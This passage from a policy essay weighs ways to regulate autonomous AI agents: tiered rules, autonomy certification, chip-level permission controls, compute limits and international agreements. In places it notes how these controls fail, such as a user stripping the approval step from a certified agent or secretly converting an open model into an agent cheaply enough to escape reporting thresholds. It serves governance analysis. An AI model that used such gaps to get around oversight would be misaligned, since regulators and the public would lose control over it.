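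Under the institute's wording, OpenAI could stay out of RT3 by selling Astra only as a chatbot. Customers could then put a loop around it, and METR's tests of other models suggest a simple loop would work well. Aguirre's wording closes this loophole, but it also means removing the scaffold doesn't move a model to a lower tier. To sell a capable general model as a tool, a developer would have to show that people can't easily convert it. Aguirre admits such a model may be hard to build, and suggests training models with poor planning ability, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

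His examples leave "easily" unclear. He lists GPT-4 as not autonomous, although people had been running it in loops since 2023. It performed poorly in those loops, so he may mean that a system counts as autonomous only if someone can easily make it a competent agent. Regulators would then need to test each model in good scaffolds and retest it as scaffolds improved.

### Detecting conversion after release

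Feng and colleagues suggest certifying the finished product instead of the model. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and evidence that it operates at a certain level of autonomy at most. Examiners would first run the agent on a set of tasks without helping it. If it reached the required success rate, it would be at level 5. If not, they would help it more in each round until it did, and the kind of help it needed would determine its level. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment, although minor changes might need only a quick review.

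Certification should work for companies that want to comply, such as a hospital supplier whose customers ask to see the certificate. But it provides no way to detect a user who removes the approval step from a certified product.

Aguirre would rely on specialised AI chips, which could require permission to keep running. A regulator could then stop a model by refusing to renew that permission. Chips could also prove their location by answering a signal quickly, because no reply can travel faster than light, and they could refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list. Only a few companies make this hardware, so regulators would have few to supervise.

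But these controls are meant for large clusters, and converting a released model takes very little computation. Training an open model to act as a coding agent cost about $2,000 in the *SERA* experiment. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, that pays for 1,000 hours, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by Aguirre's figures. This is less than a two-thousandth of the amount that companies would have to report. His accounting rules also count the computation used to train the original model and any model used to teach it. A converted model might therefore legally be over the limit, but someone who had converted it in secret would be unlikely to report it.

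Aguirre would apply the rules before release, with no exemption for models with published parameters. He says regulators should assume that if people can remove a guardrail from a widely available model, they will. This is sensible given how little it now takes to turn a model into an agent. It also means the law would have to treat nearly every capable general model with published parameters as an agent.

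### Holding the rule across firms and countries

Each firm prefers agents whatever its rivals do, but a law can solve this problem within one country. The Future of Life Institute thinks voluntary commitments can't solve it, because companies would abandon them to avoid falling behind. Casar similarly says in Roll Call that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

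Countries are harder to bind. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That same week, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The institute replies that an AI nobody can control threatens the country that builds it more than its rivals do, so the advantage of building it first would be very brief. It argues that once governments understand this, they will restrain themselves and cooperate to restrain others. It adds that countries have already banned other powerful technologies, such as human cloning and biological weapons. The reply depends on governments believing that they couldn't control the system, because a government that expected its own engineers to keep control would still have a reason to race.

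Aguirre also concedes that major powers have seldom been prevented from developing a technology they strongly wanted, and that when they held back, it was mostly by choice. His plan therefore begins with the United States and China each deciding for its own reasons not to build superintelligence. The American government would ask companies to stop training runs above the limit, and say it might lift this pause if other countries refused to do the same. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor computation, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that didn't join.

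Even a successful agreement would need its limits tightened regularly. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, after five years a developer could match a model trained at the 10^27 limit with about 10^25 FLOP (2.5^5 ≈ 98). The agency could lower the limit, but it would then have to supervise many more companies and a lot more ordinary hardware. Aguirre accepts that the limits will become harder to maintain and may eventually stop being useful, but he defends them as a way to gain time.

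Bengio proposes starting with a smaller group of countries, initially democracies. They would promise to develop advanced AI only by safe methods, not to use it to dominate other countries, and to share the benefits. Sharing the benefits would give other countries a reason to join, and the promise not to dominate would give them less reason to build agents in self-defence. But his treaty would allow agents whose developers could show they were safe, so it would require substitution only until someone could do so.
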